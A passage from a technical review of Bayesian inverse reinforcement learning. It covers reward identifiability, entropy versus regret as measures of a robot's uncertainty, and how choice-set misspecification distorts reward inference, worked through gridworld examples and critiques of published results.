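where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and a single cell has a potential of 3. The person gains 3 points on entering that cell and loses 3 on leaving it, so a route through it earns the same total as before. With discounting, the gain is 3γ, which exactly offsets a loss of 3 one step later. Over a whole path, everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last cells. All the paths have the same start, and the definition sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

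*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) credits Ng and co-authors with proving in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every MDP. Shaping doesn't change a noisy person's behavior either, because it lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a cell by the same Φ(s), and the Boltzmann rule depends only on the differences between them.

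On the first map, the total reward for each of the three routes is 16 points lower under the lava-averse hypothesis than under the stroller hypothesis. The lava-averse weights give 2 points less for every step and another 4 less for every lava cell.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step is harmless if the task never ends or always takes the same number of steps. Otherwise, it can change which route is best, because a longer route collects the constant more often. On the three-route map, adding 2 to the step weight under C changes the reward per step from -1 to +1, and the best route changes from S to L.

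If a person chooses noisily, the learner can't detect a change in the scale of the weights when β is also unknown, because halving the weights and doubling β cancel out. If the programmer fixes β at 1, the learner can detect the change, because doubling B's weights would raise M's share from 58% to 79%.

A perfect demonstrator therefore reveals less about the reward than a noisy one whose β the robot knows. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited data from an optimal policy narrow the reward down only to the set of reward functions with the same optimal actions. That set includes rescaled versions of the reward, but also reward functions that differ in how much worse the other actions are. C and D are not multiples of each other, yet a perfect demonstrator takes S under both. A noisy demonstrator makes a mistake less often when it loses more reward. At β = 1, the person takes S 72% of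 the time under C and 88% under D, so enough walks would distinguish the two.

Skalse and colleagues show that if a person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, two kinds of change to the reward leave the person's choices the same. One is shaping, and the other is possible when the reward depends on where a move ends up and the outcome is random. If the wind carries the person left or right with equal probability, rewards of +10 and −10 for the two landings have the same average as two rewards of zero, and the person's choices depend only on the average. Recorded walks also don't determine the rewards in places the person can't reach.

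### The floor under the entropy

Suppose we group the robot's hypotheses by the behaviour they predict. Each demonstration then has the same likelihood under every hypothesis in a group, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Demonstrations can move probability between groups, but the proportions within a group stay as they were in the prior.

Shannon's rule for splitting a choice into two stages gives the consequence for entropy. If g is a group and D is the set of demonstrations, then

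$$H(\theta \mid D) = H(g \mid D) + \sum_{g} P(g \mid D)\, H(\theta \mid g).$$

The first term is the uncertainty about which group is right, and demonstrations can reduce it to zero. The second is the average uncertainty within the groups, and each H(θ | g) depends only on the prior. As the robot becomes sure of the group, the total entropy approaches the prior entropy within that group.

On the first map, the lava-averse and stroller hypotheses form one group, and the other two hypotheses each form their own. With equal priors, the entropy starts at 2 bits and, if the person is lava-averse, levels off at 1 bit. If the prior had made the lava-averse hypothesis nine times as likely as the stroller, it would level off at 0.47 bits. The robot would then look more confident after the same walks, even though they provide no evidence about which of the two hypotheses is true.

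The floor also depends on which reward functions the programmer puts on the list. If the list contains eight shaped versions of every reward function, all equally likely, the entropy can't fall below 3 bits, even if the robot knows exactly how the person will behave. Two robots with different lists can therefore have entropies that differ by several bits even when they make the same predictions about the person's behavior.

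The entropy of a posterior over continuous weights has no such lower bound, which can make it more misleading. It can keep falling while the posterior stays as wide as the prior along a direction that demonstrations can't determine.

### How much of the reward demonstrations can determine

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how large this ambiguity is for a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. This person's choices follow a softmax rule much like the Boltzmann rule. The result applies to an endless task with discounting and assumes that the robot already knows how likely the person is to take each action in each cell. Even then, whatever value one assigns to each cell, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

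Counting the unknowns shows why. On a 6-by-6 grid with five actions, a reward function that gives each action in each cell its own reward has 36 × 5 = 180 numbers. The action probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only 36 × 4 = 144 independent numbers. That leaves 36 free, one per cell, which correspond to the potentials. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, where the ambiguity again consists of shaping and changes to the reward in places the person never visits.

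Extra knowledge can remove the free numbers. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), van der Laan and co-authors showed that the reward becomes fully identifiable if the robot knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every cell. For example, if the robot knows that standing still earns zero reward in every cell, it has 36 equations for the 36 unknowns.

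The reward is easier to identify in most gridworlds, because their designers assume that it depends only on the cell. For such rewards in a deterministic world, Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for the behaviour to determine the reward up to a constant. Two cells are linked if some third cell has a move to each of them, and chains of these links must connect the whole map.

A grid can fail this test if every move goes up, down, left or right to a neighbouring cell. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move from a black cell leads to a white one and vice versa, so no link connects the two colours. The robot can't tell whether the person finds white cells slightly better than black ones, because the person has to alternate between them. A move that stays in place would connect the colours, because the person could then choose between staying on black and stepping to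 white.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar condition for tasks with a deadline. It proves that, in a deterministic world with the path-level Boltzmann rule, unlimited demonstrations determine the total reward of every path, up to a constant shared by paths with the same start. Recovering the reward of each move from those totals means solving a system of linear equations, one per path, which has a unique solution only if the paths are varied enough.

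Kim and colleagues show that when every move can eventually lead to every other, the rewards of single moves remain ambiguous if some number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. On the chessboard, every loop has an even length. Adding one point to each move from a black cell and subtracting one from each move from a white cell changes the total reward by the same amount for all walks of the same length from the same start. With a loop of odd length or a "stay" move, and a long enough deadline, the rewards are unique up to a constant. They therefore advise neuroscientists studying mice in a maze to let the mice stay in place.

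With no deadline, a single environment never determines general rewards. A deadline makes a difference because it leaves the potential of the last cell in the total. Different paths end in different cells, so most shaping then changes what the person does. The robot has to know when the deadline falls and what the person gains from finishing in each cell. Randomness can also remove the person's influence altogether. In an example from Kim and colleagues, every action sends the person to a random state, so their behaviour can't show that one state is worth 10 points more than the rest.

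A second environment helps because the same potential has different effects under different dynamics. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward function but face sufficiently different transition rules or discount factors, their behaviour together determines the reward up to a constant. On the 6-by-6 grid, one environment leaves 36 numbers free, while two give 180 equations in 72 unknowns, which are the two people's values for each cell. The two settings must differ enough for the equations to be independent. If the settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour cause large errors in the reward.

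Changing the discount factor helps in a similar way. Someone who walks towards a garden may enjoy the path or only the garden at the end. A less patient person with the same reward gives the garden less weight, so comparing their behaviour shows how much of the attraction lies in the path. Cao and colleagues describe this separation of present from future rewards as the basic difficulty of the problem.

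Asking for a different kind of feedback can also help. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons between whole paths from the start leave some shaping undetermined. Comparisons between any fragments of paths determine the reward of every possible move, because a fragment can be a single step and the person can compare it with doing nothing. The proof assumes unlimited answers and exactly Boltzmann noise. If the person never errs, the answers reveal only how they rank the fragments.

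### Grouping equivalent rewards

The entropy floor disappears if the robot adds up the probabilities in each group and measures the entropy over groups. On the first map, the groups have prior probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the entropy starts at 1.5 bits and can fall to zero.

With four hypotheses, the groups are easy to see in a table. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, developed a way to find such groups when the weights are continuous. They wanted to find good reward functions with few rounds of planning. Their search uses the results for similar reward functions to predict how well an untested one will fit. This requires a measure of similarity, and the distance between weight vectors is a poor one because two vectors in their 6-by-6 gridworld, where an agent collects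 coins, can lie far apart and fit the 50 demonstrations equally well.

They replace each weight vector θ with a number computed from a demonstrated path τ and a random sample F of other paths with the same start and length:

$$\rho_\tau(\theta) = \frac{\exp(R_\theta(\tau))}{\exp(R_\theta(\tau)) + \sum_{\tau' \in F} \exp(R_\theta(\tau'))}.$$

This looks like the Boltzmann likelihood, but the sum is over a small sample of paths instead of all of them. Calculating this number for each of several demonstrations gives the reward function's coordinates. Shaping multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor if the paths also end in the same cell, or by nearly the same factor if they are very long. Equivalent reward functions therefore have the same coordinates, and functions that fit the demonstrations about equally well have similar coordinates.

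The converse can fail when there are few demonstrations. On the three-route map, with M as the demonstrated path and S and L as the sample, A and C both get a posterior probability of 0.265, although A predicts L and C predicts S. Adding a demonstration along L separates them, raising A to 0.721 and lowering C to 0.013. A robot that merged the two hypotheses after one demonstration would hide uncertainty that affects its choice of route.

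Balakrishnan and colleagues did not use their projection to measure entropy, but its coordinates would work for this if the robot had enough varied paths. A robot that only needs a plan can group the weights more coarsely, by their best route. After one walk along S, the entropy of the weights is 1.45 bits, but the entropy of the best route is only 0.58 bits, because C and D have the same best route. After one walk along L, the figures are 0.89 and 0.88 bits, so the robot knows more about the weights than it does after S but less about which route to take.

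Grouping by best route still treats all mistakes alike. Under A, taking M instead of L loses 1 point, while taking S loses 4. When small losses are acceptable, the robot needs a measure that accounts for the size of each loss.

### The probability that the robot's plan is good enough

One such measure is the posterior probability that the robot's policy loses no more than a stated amount ε. PAC-EIG uses a criterion of this kind to choose demonstrations. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to decide when the robot can stop asking for them. Their robot declares the demonstrations D sufficient when

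$$P\big(\text{regret}(\pi_{\text{robot}}, R^*) \le \varepsilon \mid D\big) \ge \alpha,$$

where R\* is the person's true reward function and α is the required confidence, usually 0.95. The policy π_robot is the best one for the most probable reward function.

Since the scale of a reward is often arbitrary, a limit of "2 points" may mean nothing. Trinh and colleagues divide the loss by what a policy of random moves would lose:

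$$\text{regret}(\pi, R) = \frac{V_R(\text{best}) - V_R(\pi)}{V_R(\text{best}) - V_R(\text{random})}.$$

Here π is the robot's policy, and V_R is the expected total reward of a policy under R. A regret of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. Scaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same number, and the shaping terms cancel in both differences. Equivalent reward functions therefore give the same regret, so the robot doesn't have to group them first.

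The robot cannot compute its regret under R\*, which it doesn't know, so it uses the posterior. After each demonstration it

1. draws reward functions from the posterior by MCMC and finds the best policy for the most probable one;
2. computes the regret of that policy under every reward function in the sample;
3. sorts the regrets and takes a high percentile, known as the value-at-risk;
4. stops if that value is at most ε, and otherwise asks for another demonstration.

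A small sample could make the robot's estimate of the percentile too low by chance, so the robot picks a slightly higher position in the sorted list. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, it uses the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th, which gives it 95% confidence that the true percentile is no higher.

The exact posteriors on the three-route map show how differently this rule and entropy behave. Suppose a random policy takes each route with probability 1/3, and the person walks the same route every time. For any ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the robot stops at the following points.

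| Route walked each time | Walks before the robot stops | Probability that its route is best | Entropy of the weights (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 0.966 | 1.15 |
| L | 3 | 0.975 | 0.17 |
| M | 5 | 0.960 | 0.29 |

A learner that stopped only once the entropy fell below 0.3 bits would stop at the same points for L and M. For S, it would keep asking, because it would still need to determine whether the person enjoys lava or is indifferent to it. Trinh and colleagues did not compare their rule with an entropy threshold, but they name that comparison as future work.

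They compared it instead with two stopping rules borrowed from supervised learning. One stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations, and the other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy reproduces all of them. The tests used a gridworld, a driving task, a simulated moon landing and a continuous world with a lava pit. In the first two, a demonstration was a single move. The simulated demonstrators acted optimally, and ε ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

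In the gridworld and the driving task, the regret rule had an F1 score close to 1 at every threshold. This score falls when the robot stops too early or fails to stop once its policy is good enough. The rule needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out test, though their F1 scores did not differ significantly. The rule that waited for a stable policy used a median of 12% fewer demonstrations than the regret rule in these two tasks, but was wrong much more often. A policy can stay the same just because successive demonstrations repeat the same information.

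Older guarantees that don't use a posterior would have required too many demonstrations to be useful here. On a common set of gridworlds, a bound by Abbeel and Ng required 1,624,056 demonstrations to reach a threshold of 0.1, and one by Syed and Schapire required 3,654,126. Those bounds rely on estimating how often the demonstrator visits each state. The Bayesian robot needs far fewer partly because it assumes much more, including a prior and a model of how the person chooses.

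When the robot used the ActiveVaR rule to pick the state for the next demonstration, the proportion of states in which it needed demonstrations fell by about 13%. Trinh and colleagues also tested the rule with 11 people, setting ε to 0.3.

| | Regret rule | Stable policy | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld: share of states demonstrated | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Gridworld: rating out of 5 | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
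| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Driving: rating out of 5 | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reductions in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With this rule, people needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, who chose states at random. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people picked more informative states. People's moves were less reliable, with 14% suboptimal in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task.

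### Both measures depend on the same posterior

The robot computes the probability of low regret from the same posterior as the entropy, so if the posterior is wrong, both are wrong. A high probability of low regret therefore doesn't guarantee low regret under the person's true reward. Suppose someone with D's weights, who enjoys lava, is on the phone and wanders along L twice. The robot gives A a probability of 0.92, and the posterior's entropy falls to 0.40 bits. The robot also calculates a probability above 0.999 that taking L loses at most 1 point, when the true loss is 6 points.

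In a separate experiment, Trinh and colleagues tested their stopping rule by replacing a growing share of the simulated demonstrations with suboptimal ones. The robot's judgement about whether it had seen enough stayed above 95% accurate until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of false alarms, in which the robot stopped although its regret was too high, stayed below 5% only until around 20% were suboptimal. These results concern scattered mistakes and provide little evidence about a false model of the person that distorts every demonstration in the same direction.

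### When the robot takes the reward to a new map

Uncertainty that causes no regret on one map can cause regret on another. Suppose a perfect demonstrator has taken S, and the robot's posterior is split evenly between C and D. The posterior has 1 bit of entropy, but the robot has no regret on the three-route map. A new map offers one route with 4 steps and no lava, and another with 6 steps and 3 lava cells. The first is better under C, with a return of −4 against −6, and the second is better under D, with −3 against −4. Each route has a probability of 1/2 of being the better one.

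Shaping is safe on a new map only if the reward depends on the cell the agent actually enters. A learner that stores one reward per action can violate this condition. Suppose moving right leads into a cell with a potential of 3, so the learner adds 3 points to that move and subtracts 3 from every move out of the cell. If someone then builds a wall in front of the cell, moving right leaves the agent where it was. The agent still gets the 3 points, but it never enters the cell and so never has them subtracted for leaving. It may therefore keep moving into the wall.

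Random outcomes cause an even larger problem. If the wind is equally likely to blow a move left or right, rewards of +10 for landing left and −10 for landing right average to zero, so demonstrations can't distinguish them from two rewards of zero. On a new map where the wind always blows left, the move is worth 10 points under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the reward depends on the landing place, the demonstrations place no limit on the average reward of a move whose outcomes have changed. The problem disappears if the designer can rule out rewards that depend on the landing place.

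The robot does not always have to identify the whole reward before it moves. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a reward learned on one map carries over to a second if the weight combinations that demonstrations can reveal on the first map overlap enough with those that determine behaviour on the second. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer without full identification.

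A robot that knows its next map can check this before acting by planning on that map under each reward function in its posterior and recomputing the probability of low regret. For the robot split between C and D, the probability that its route is best falls from 1 on the old map to 1/2 on the new one, but the entropy is 1 bit on both maps.

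## A gridworld experiment that measured both entropy and regret

Freedman and colleagues describe choice set misspecification, in which a robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing between. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The same shop sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, likes paying more and wants fewer peanuts.

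Jeon and colleagues had warned that a robot learning from demonstrations may get the choice set wrong, because nobody observes that set. Freedman and colleagues measured how this mistake changes the entropy of the robot's posterior and how much true reward the robot loses by acting on that posterior.

### Two choice sets and five classes

C_H is the set of demonstrations the person could have given, and C_R is the set the robot assumes the person could have given. C_R can include demonstrations the robot couldn't perform itself. For example, a robot on wheels may know that the person can climb stairs.

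The person picks a demonstration from C_H, and the robot computes its likelihoods with C_R in the denominator. If the person does something outside C_R, the robot has observed an event that was impossible under its model. It can then infer that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe default policy. Freedman and colleagues study the cases where the demonstration belongs to both sets, so the robot gets no such warning.

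They sort these cases by how the two sets overlap and by where the best demonstration is. The best demonstration, c\*, is the one with the highest true reward in either set.

| | C_R is a smaller set inside C_H | C_R contains C_H and more | Each set has something the other lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets contain c\* | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Only C_R contains c\* | impossible | B2 | B3 |

In the B classes, the robot believes the person had an option better than any they actually had. B1 cannot exist, because a subset of C_H contains nothing outside C_H. The table also has no row for a c\* that only the person has, because the person would choose it and the robot would notice at once. That argument assumes the person always picks the best option available, as the simulated people in the experiment did.

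### Entropy change and regret

The robot's belief with the true choice set is B_H, and its belief with the assumed set is B_R. Both use the same demonstration and the same prior. The entropy change is

$$\Delta H = H(B_H) - H(B_R).$$

The mistake has made the robot overconfident (more certain than the demonstration justifies) if ΔH is positive, and underconfident if ΔH is negative.

To measure regret, Freedman and colleagues plan one path with the average reward under B_H and another with the average reward under B_R. They score both paths by the true reward and subtract the second score from the first. Regret can be negative because the baseline is what the same robot would have done if it had known the choice set. Trinh and colleagues' stopping rule instead compared the robot with the best possible policy.

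The three-route map has an example of negative regret. Suppose hypothesis B is true, so the person's lava weight is −2, and they can take only M or L. They take M. This shows only that they prefer M to L, which fits every hypothesis except A fairly well. With β = 1, the average lava weight is −0.53 and the robot plans to take S, for a true reward of −8. If the robot wrongly thinks S was also available, it concludes that the person rejected S as well. The average lava weight is then −1.71, and the robot plans to take M, for a true reward of −7 and a regret of −1. The mistake helps because the person would have rejected S if it had been available.

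The same map can illustrate all five classes. The class letters are unrelated to hypotheses A to D. In each row below, the person takes the best available route, which is always M.

| Class | True hypothesis | C_H | C_R | ΔH (bits) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | B | S, M, L | S, M | +0.13 | 0 |
| A2 | B | S, M | S, M, L | −0.13 | 0 |
| A3 | B | S, M | M, L | −0.21 | 1 |
| B2 | A | S, M | S, M, L | −0.13 | 0 |
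| B3 | A | S, M | M, L | −0.21 | 3 |

The rows for A3 and B3 have the same choice sets and the same walk, so the robot has the same belief in both. The entropy change is therefore the same, and the robot plans the same route, S. Only the person's true weights differ. Compared with M, the person loses 1 point under B and 3 under A.

### How the experiment worked

The main experiment used the four 20-by-20 lava grids with a limit of 35 steps. The goal weight was fixed at 2.0, and the robot had a uniform prior over the other two weights, one for lava and the other applied at each step the agent stays alive.

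The pairs of weights lie on a circle, so the hypotheses differ in the signs and ratio of the two weights but not in their overall size. (The printed equation, w_lava + w_alive = 1, describes a straight line, but Freedman and colleagues presumably meant that the squares of the weights sum to 1.) The average of points spread around a circle lies near the centre, so a robot that has learned little ends up with two small weights and mostly heads for the goal.

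Each trial went as follows:

1. The program listed every path that is optimal under at least one pair of weights. This was the master set for that grid.
2. It drew C_H and C_R at random from the master set, in a way that fitted the class under test.
3. The simulated person gave one demonstration, the path in C_H with the highest true reward.
4. The robot computed B_H and B_R from that demonstration.
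5. The program used value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to find the best policy for the average reward under each belief, and scored the two resulting paths by the true reward.

Each class had 24 trials, six pairs of choice sets on each of four grids. The reported regrets must be for single trials, even though the formula for regret averages over the four grids, which would leave only six values per class. The plots give N = 24, and the figures for B3 are inconsistent with six values. If one of six regrets was 24.7 and none was below −1.0, their mean would be at least 3.3, but the reported mean is 2.059.

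Freedman and colleagues describe B_H as the "correct" belief, but it is correct only about the choice set, because the simulated person never made a mistake while the robot used the Boltzmann rule, which allows for mistakes. They don't give the value of β or the unit of entropy, either here or in the 2020 workshop version. Their only mention of β in connection with the results is that the proof keeps it fixed. If they used natural logarithms, as much software does by default, an entropy change of 0.256 would be 0.37 bits. The missing β matters more because β determines how far one demonstration can move the posterior, and therefore how large any entropy change can be.

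### What the robot's mistakes did to entropy and regret

The entropy results for three of the classes appear only in a box plot, so for these the table gives the sign of the median or a description.

| Class | Entropy change | Mean regret | Standard deviation of regret | Range of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | mean +0.256 | 0.04 | 0.49 | not reported |
| A2 | mean −0.256 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not reported |
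| A3 | median positive | −0.001 | 0.60 | −1.11 to 1.17 |
| B2 | median negative | 0.228 | 0.64 | −1.00 to 1.64 |
| B3 | overlaps all other classes | 2.059 | 6.38 | −1.00 to 24.73 |

The middle half of the entropy changes ran from 0.115 to 0.415 for A1 and from −0.415 to −0.115 for A2. The middle halves for A1 and A3 did not overlap with those for A2 and B2. A robot that assumed too few options therefore tended to be overconfident, and one that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. In the example of negative regret on the three-route map, however, the robot assumed too many options and its entropy was 0.08 bits too low.

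The median regret was zero in every class. Freedman and colleagues take this to mean that the wrong choice set often changed the robot's belief without changing its plan, as in three of the five rows for the three-route map.

The mean regret for B3 is about nine times that for B2, but it depends on a few trials. The worst trial accounts for half of the mean. The other 23 trials average 1.07, which is still well above the mean of every other class. The standard deviation is too large for a single extreme trial to explain, so at least one other trial must have had a regret above 9. With 24 trials, the standard error of the mean is about 1.3, so the average regret in B3 is poorly estimated. The trials do show that B3 can produce very high regret, since its highest value was 15 times the highest in B2 and 21 times the highest in A3.

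One table gives lower quartiles of regret that exceed the upper ones, which is impossible. The lower and upper quartiles are 0.1664 and 0.0 for A1, and 0.0 and −0.1664 for A2. The workshop version has the same numbers. Freedman and colleagues either swapped the two columns or put the minus signs on the wrong class. A swap seems more likely, since it would put the middle half of A2 between −0.1664 and 0, and they write that regret tends to be negative in A2. The error doesn't affect the means.

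The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other to the last printed digit. Separate random draws would not match this closely, so the A2 trials were almost certainly the A1 trials with the two choice sets swapped.

### How the robot comes to believe the opposite of the truth

Freedman and colleagues explain the extreme results in B3 with an example. A person who dislikes both lava and extra steps has only two paths to choose from, both poor, and chooses the one with slightly less lava.

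Suppose first that the robot's choice set contains both of these paths and a few others, which makes this a case of B2. Some of the others are shorter than the demonstration but cross just as much lava. Because the person didn't take one of those, the robot infers that they most likely prefer longer paths. The posterior peaks at a negative weight for lava, which is right, and a positive weight for steps, which is wrong. The robot gets lava right because its choice set still includes the other path the person had, which crosses more lava.

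Suppose the robot's set leaves that path out and contains only the demonstration and some better paths. This is a case of B3. The demonstration is then the longest path in the set and the one with the most lava, so the robot infers that the person wanted as many steps and as much lava as possible, and the posterior peaks at positive weights for both.

Acting on that belief loses a lot of reward. The goal is only 19 diagonal steps from the start, but a robot that believes steps and lava give positive reward has an incentive to use all 35 steps and spend as many as possible in the lava.

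The Boltzmann formula shows when this reversal can happen. Let n be the number of paths in C_R. If the demonstration is the best of these paths under the true weights, its likelihood is at least 1/n, because no term in the denominator is larger than the numerator. If it is the worst, its likelihood is at most 1/n, because no term is smaller than the numerator. When all the paths reach the goal, reversing the signs of the lava and step weights reverses the ranking of the paths, so the best becomes the worst.

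In the A classes, the person demonstrates c\*, the best path in C_R. The likelihood of this demonstration is at least 1/n under the true weights and at most 1/n under their negation, so with a uniform prior, the negated weights can't end up more probable than the true ones. If the person instead demonstrates the worst path in C_R, the inequalities reverse, and the negated weights are always at least as probable as the true ones.

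In B2, the robot's set includes every path the person had. The person chose the best of those, so if they had more than one, the set also contains a path no better than the demonstration. In B3, the set may contain no path worse than the demonstration. The three-route map shows this on a small scale. A person with A's weights, who dislikes lava most, can take S or M and takes M, but the robot assumes they could have taken M or L. The probability of A falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and D, under which the person enjoys lava, becomes the most probable hypothesis at 0.33.

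### When people assume that a path must end at the goal

Randomly drawn choice sets may not resemble the mistakes robots make about real people, so Freedman and colleagues added a more realistic case on a fifth grid. The simulated person considers only paths that end at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot considers every path that is optimal under some pair of weights, including one that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal.

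The person doesn't think of the lava-free path and demonstrates a long one that crosses some lava and ends at the goal. The robot assumes that they considered the lava-free path and rejected it, so it infers what Freedman and colleagues call a very incorrect distribution over rewards. The entropy change is −0.614 and the regret is 0.666. The robot is less certain than it should be, and its plan is worse than the one it would have made with the right choice set.

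This is one example on one map, which the researchers designed to demonstrate the effect, but it shows that a small and natural misunderstanding can be enough to cause it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a related conclusion about models of the person in general in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

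Freedman and colleagues suggest that programmers who are unsure should give the robot a large choice set, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. If C_R contains every possible path, B3 can't occur. But B2 still can, and the goal example belongs to B2 because the robot's set contains all the person's paths and a better one. A large choice set therefore works well only if the person could have shown the best path. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend small choice sets instead, because they proved that assuming too many alternatives makes the robot overconfident when the person is perfectly rational.

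Freedman and colleagues also suggest that a robot might learn to recognise implausible combinations of choice set and demonstration, and then ask the person what their options were. They left this for future work.

### Why the mistakes can cancel out on average

The mirrored results for A1 and A2 follow from a theorem. Suppose pairs of choice sets are drawn at random, and each pair is as likely as the same pair in reverse order. If the demonstrator would give the same demonstration c from either set, the expected regret is zero.

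To prove it, let R(C, c) be the true reward that the robot collects if it interprets c with the choice set C and acts on the result. If the person's real set is X and the robot assumes Y, then

$$\text{Regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c) - R(Y, c) = -\big[R(Y, c) - R(X, c)\big] = -\text{Regret}(Y, X).$$

Exchanging the sets changes the sign of the regret. Both versions of each pair are equally likely, so their regrets cancel and the average is zero. Replacing R with the entropy of the robot's belief gives the same result for ΔH.

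Swapping the two sets of routes in the example of negative regret shows the cancellation. When the person could take M or L and the robot assumed all three routes were available, the regret was −1. If the person can take all three and the robot assumes only M and L, the person still takes M. The robot that knows the true set now plans M and the mistaken one plans S, so the regret is +1.

The proof assumes that the person would give the same demonstration from both sets. A person who never errs gives the same demonstration in the A classes, because both sets contain c\*, but not in the B classes. In the B2 row for the three-route map, exchanging the sets would give the person access to L, and they would take it. If the person makes mistakes, the assumption fails even in the A classes. Someone with B's weights takes M 58% of the time when all three routes are open, but 73% of the time when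 L is closed. The theorem therefore requires a person who chooses perfectly, even though the robot models the person as making errors.

The theorem also applies to A3 by itself, since exchanging the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair. The average regret and the average entropy change in A3 should therefore both be zero. The measured mean regret, −0.001, is close to that. Freedman and colleagues interpret the positive median entropy change as a tendency towards overconfidence, but with 24 trials it may be chance. It could also come from the way the program drew the sets, if C_R was usually smaller than C_H.

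*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the experiment as showing that some types of misspecification may lead to no losses at all. This is true only on average, since individual regrets in A1 and A2 had a standard deviation of 0.49, with some robots losing reward and others gaining it. These gains and losses don't cancel out for a programmer who always makes the same kind of mistake. For example, a programmer who assumes every path is available to everyone will produce A2 and B2 cases but never the A1 cases that mirror A2.

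### What the entropy change leaves out

Entropy change predicted regret poorly across the classes. In A1, the robot was clearly overconfident but had almost no regret on average. B3 had by far the most regret, but its entropy changes overlapped with those of every other class. In the goal example, the robot was underconfident and wrong. A programmer who looked only for overconfident robots would have flagged many of the harmless A1 cases and missed the goal example.

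This is because ΔH compares how widely two beliefs spread their probability, while regret depends on which hypotheses receive it. In a B3 case, the robot may move as much probability towards the opposite of the truth as it should have moved towards the truth. Its belief then has the same entropy as the belief it should have reached, so ΔH is zero.

Freedman and colleagues don't report a trial-by-trial comparison of ΔH and regret, so the experiment doesn't show how closely the two are related within a class. They also report only the difference between two entropies, which a robot in use can't compute because it doesn't have the true choice set. It can compute only the entropy of its own belief, and the experiment doesn't show whether robots with lower entropy had less regret.

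The setting was also artificial in ways that affect the size of the effects. The simulated people never erred, and the robot had only two weights to learn. Freedman and colleagues say that drawing choice sets at random is unrealistic, and they planned to base later ones on actual human biases. Random sets probably misrepresent how often each class occurs, so we can't use the averages to predict how much a real robot would lose.

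Each robot also saw only one demonstration, so it had little chance to become confident in a wrong answer. On the three-route map, the B3 robot has an entropy of 1.87 bits after one walk along M and still gives the true hypothesis, A, a probability of 0.09. The person can't take L, so they will walk M every time. After 20 walks, the robot's entropy is 0.95 bits. It gives D a probability of 0.65, C a probability of 0.35, and A a probability below one in a hundred billion. After the same 20 walks, a robot that knew the true choice set would give A a probability of 0.995 and have an entropy of 0.05 bits. The entropy change is −0.91 bits, so by this measure the mistaken robot is underconfident, even though it gives the true hypothesis almost no probability.

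## Whether assuming more alternatives makes the robot too confident

Freedman and colleagues found overconfidence mostly in robots that assumed too few alternatives, and they suggest a large choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest a small one because they proved that assuming too many alternatives makes the robot overconfident.

Jonnavittula and Losey use a robot that knows the true choice set as their gold standard, and they define risk as the gap between a robot's entropy and the gold standard's. A robot with less entropy than the gold standard is risk-seeking, and one with more is risk-averse. Risk-seeking therefore means the same as a positive ΔH, so the disagreement isn't about definitions.

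### The case for assuming fewer alternatives

Jonnavittula and Losey work on robot arms for people with disabilities, who often can't show the robot what they want. In their main example, someone steers an arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee upright, but can't avoid spilling three quarters of the cup. The robot considers two rewards, one for keeping the cup upright and one for spilling, and gives them equal priors. If it assumes that the person could have shown anything from no spill to an empty cup, the demonstration spills more than most of the alternatives, so for any β above zero the robot concludes that the person wants to spill.

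The proof assumes that the person always picks the best path in their choice set, that the robot's likelihood reflects this, and that no two paths have the same reward. The likelihood of a demonstration is then 1 under every hypothesis that makes it the best path in C_R, and 0 under the rest. Each extra alternative adds a path whose reward the demonstration must exceed, so enlarging C_R can eliminate hypotheses but cannot restore them. The robot therefore keeps the same hypotheses as the gold standard or fewer if it assumes too many alternatives, and the same ones or more if it assumes too few.

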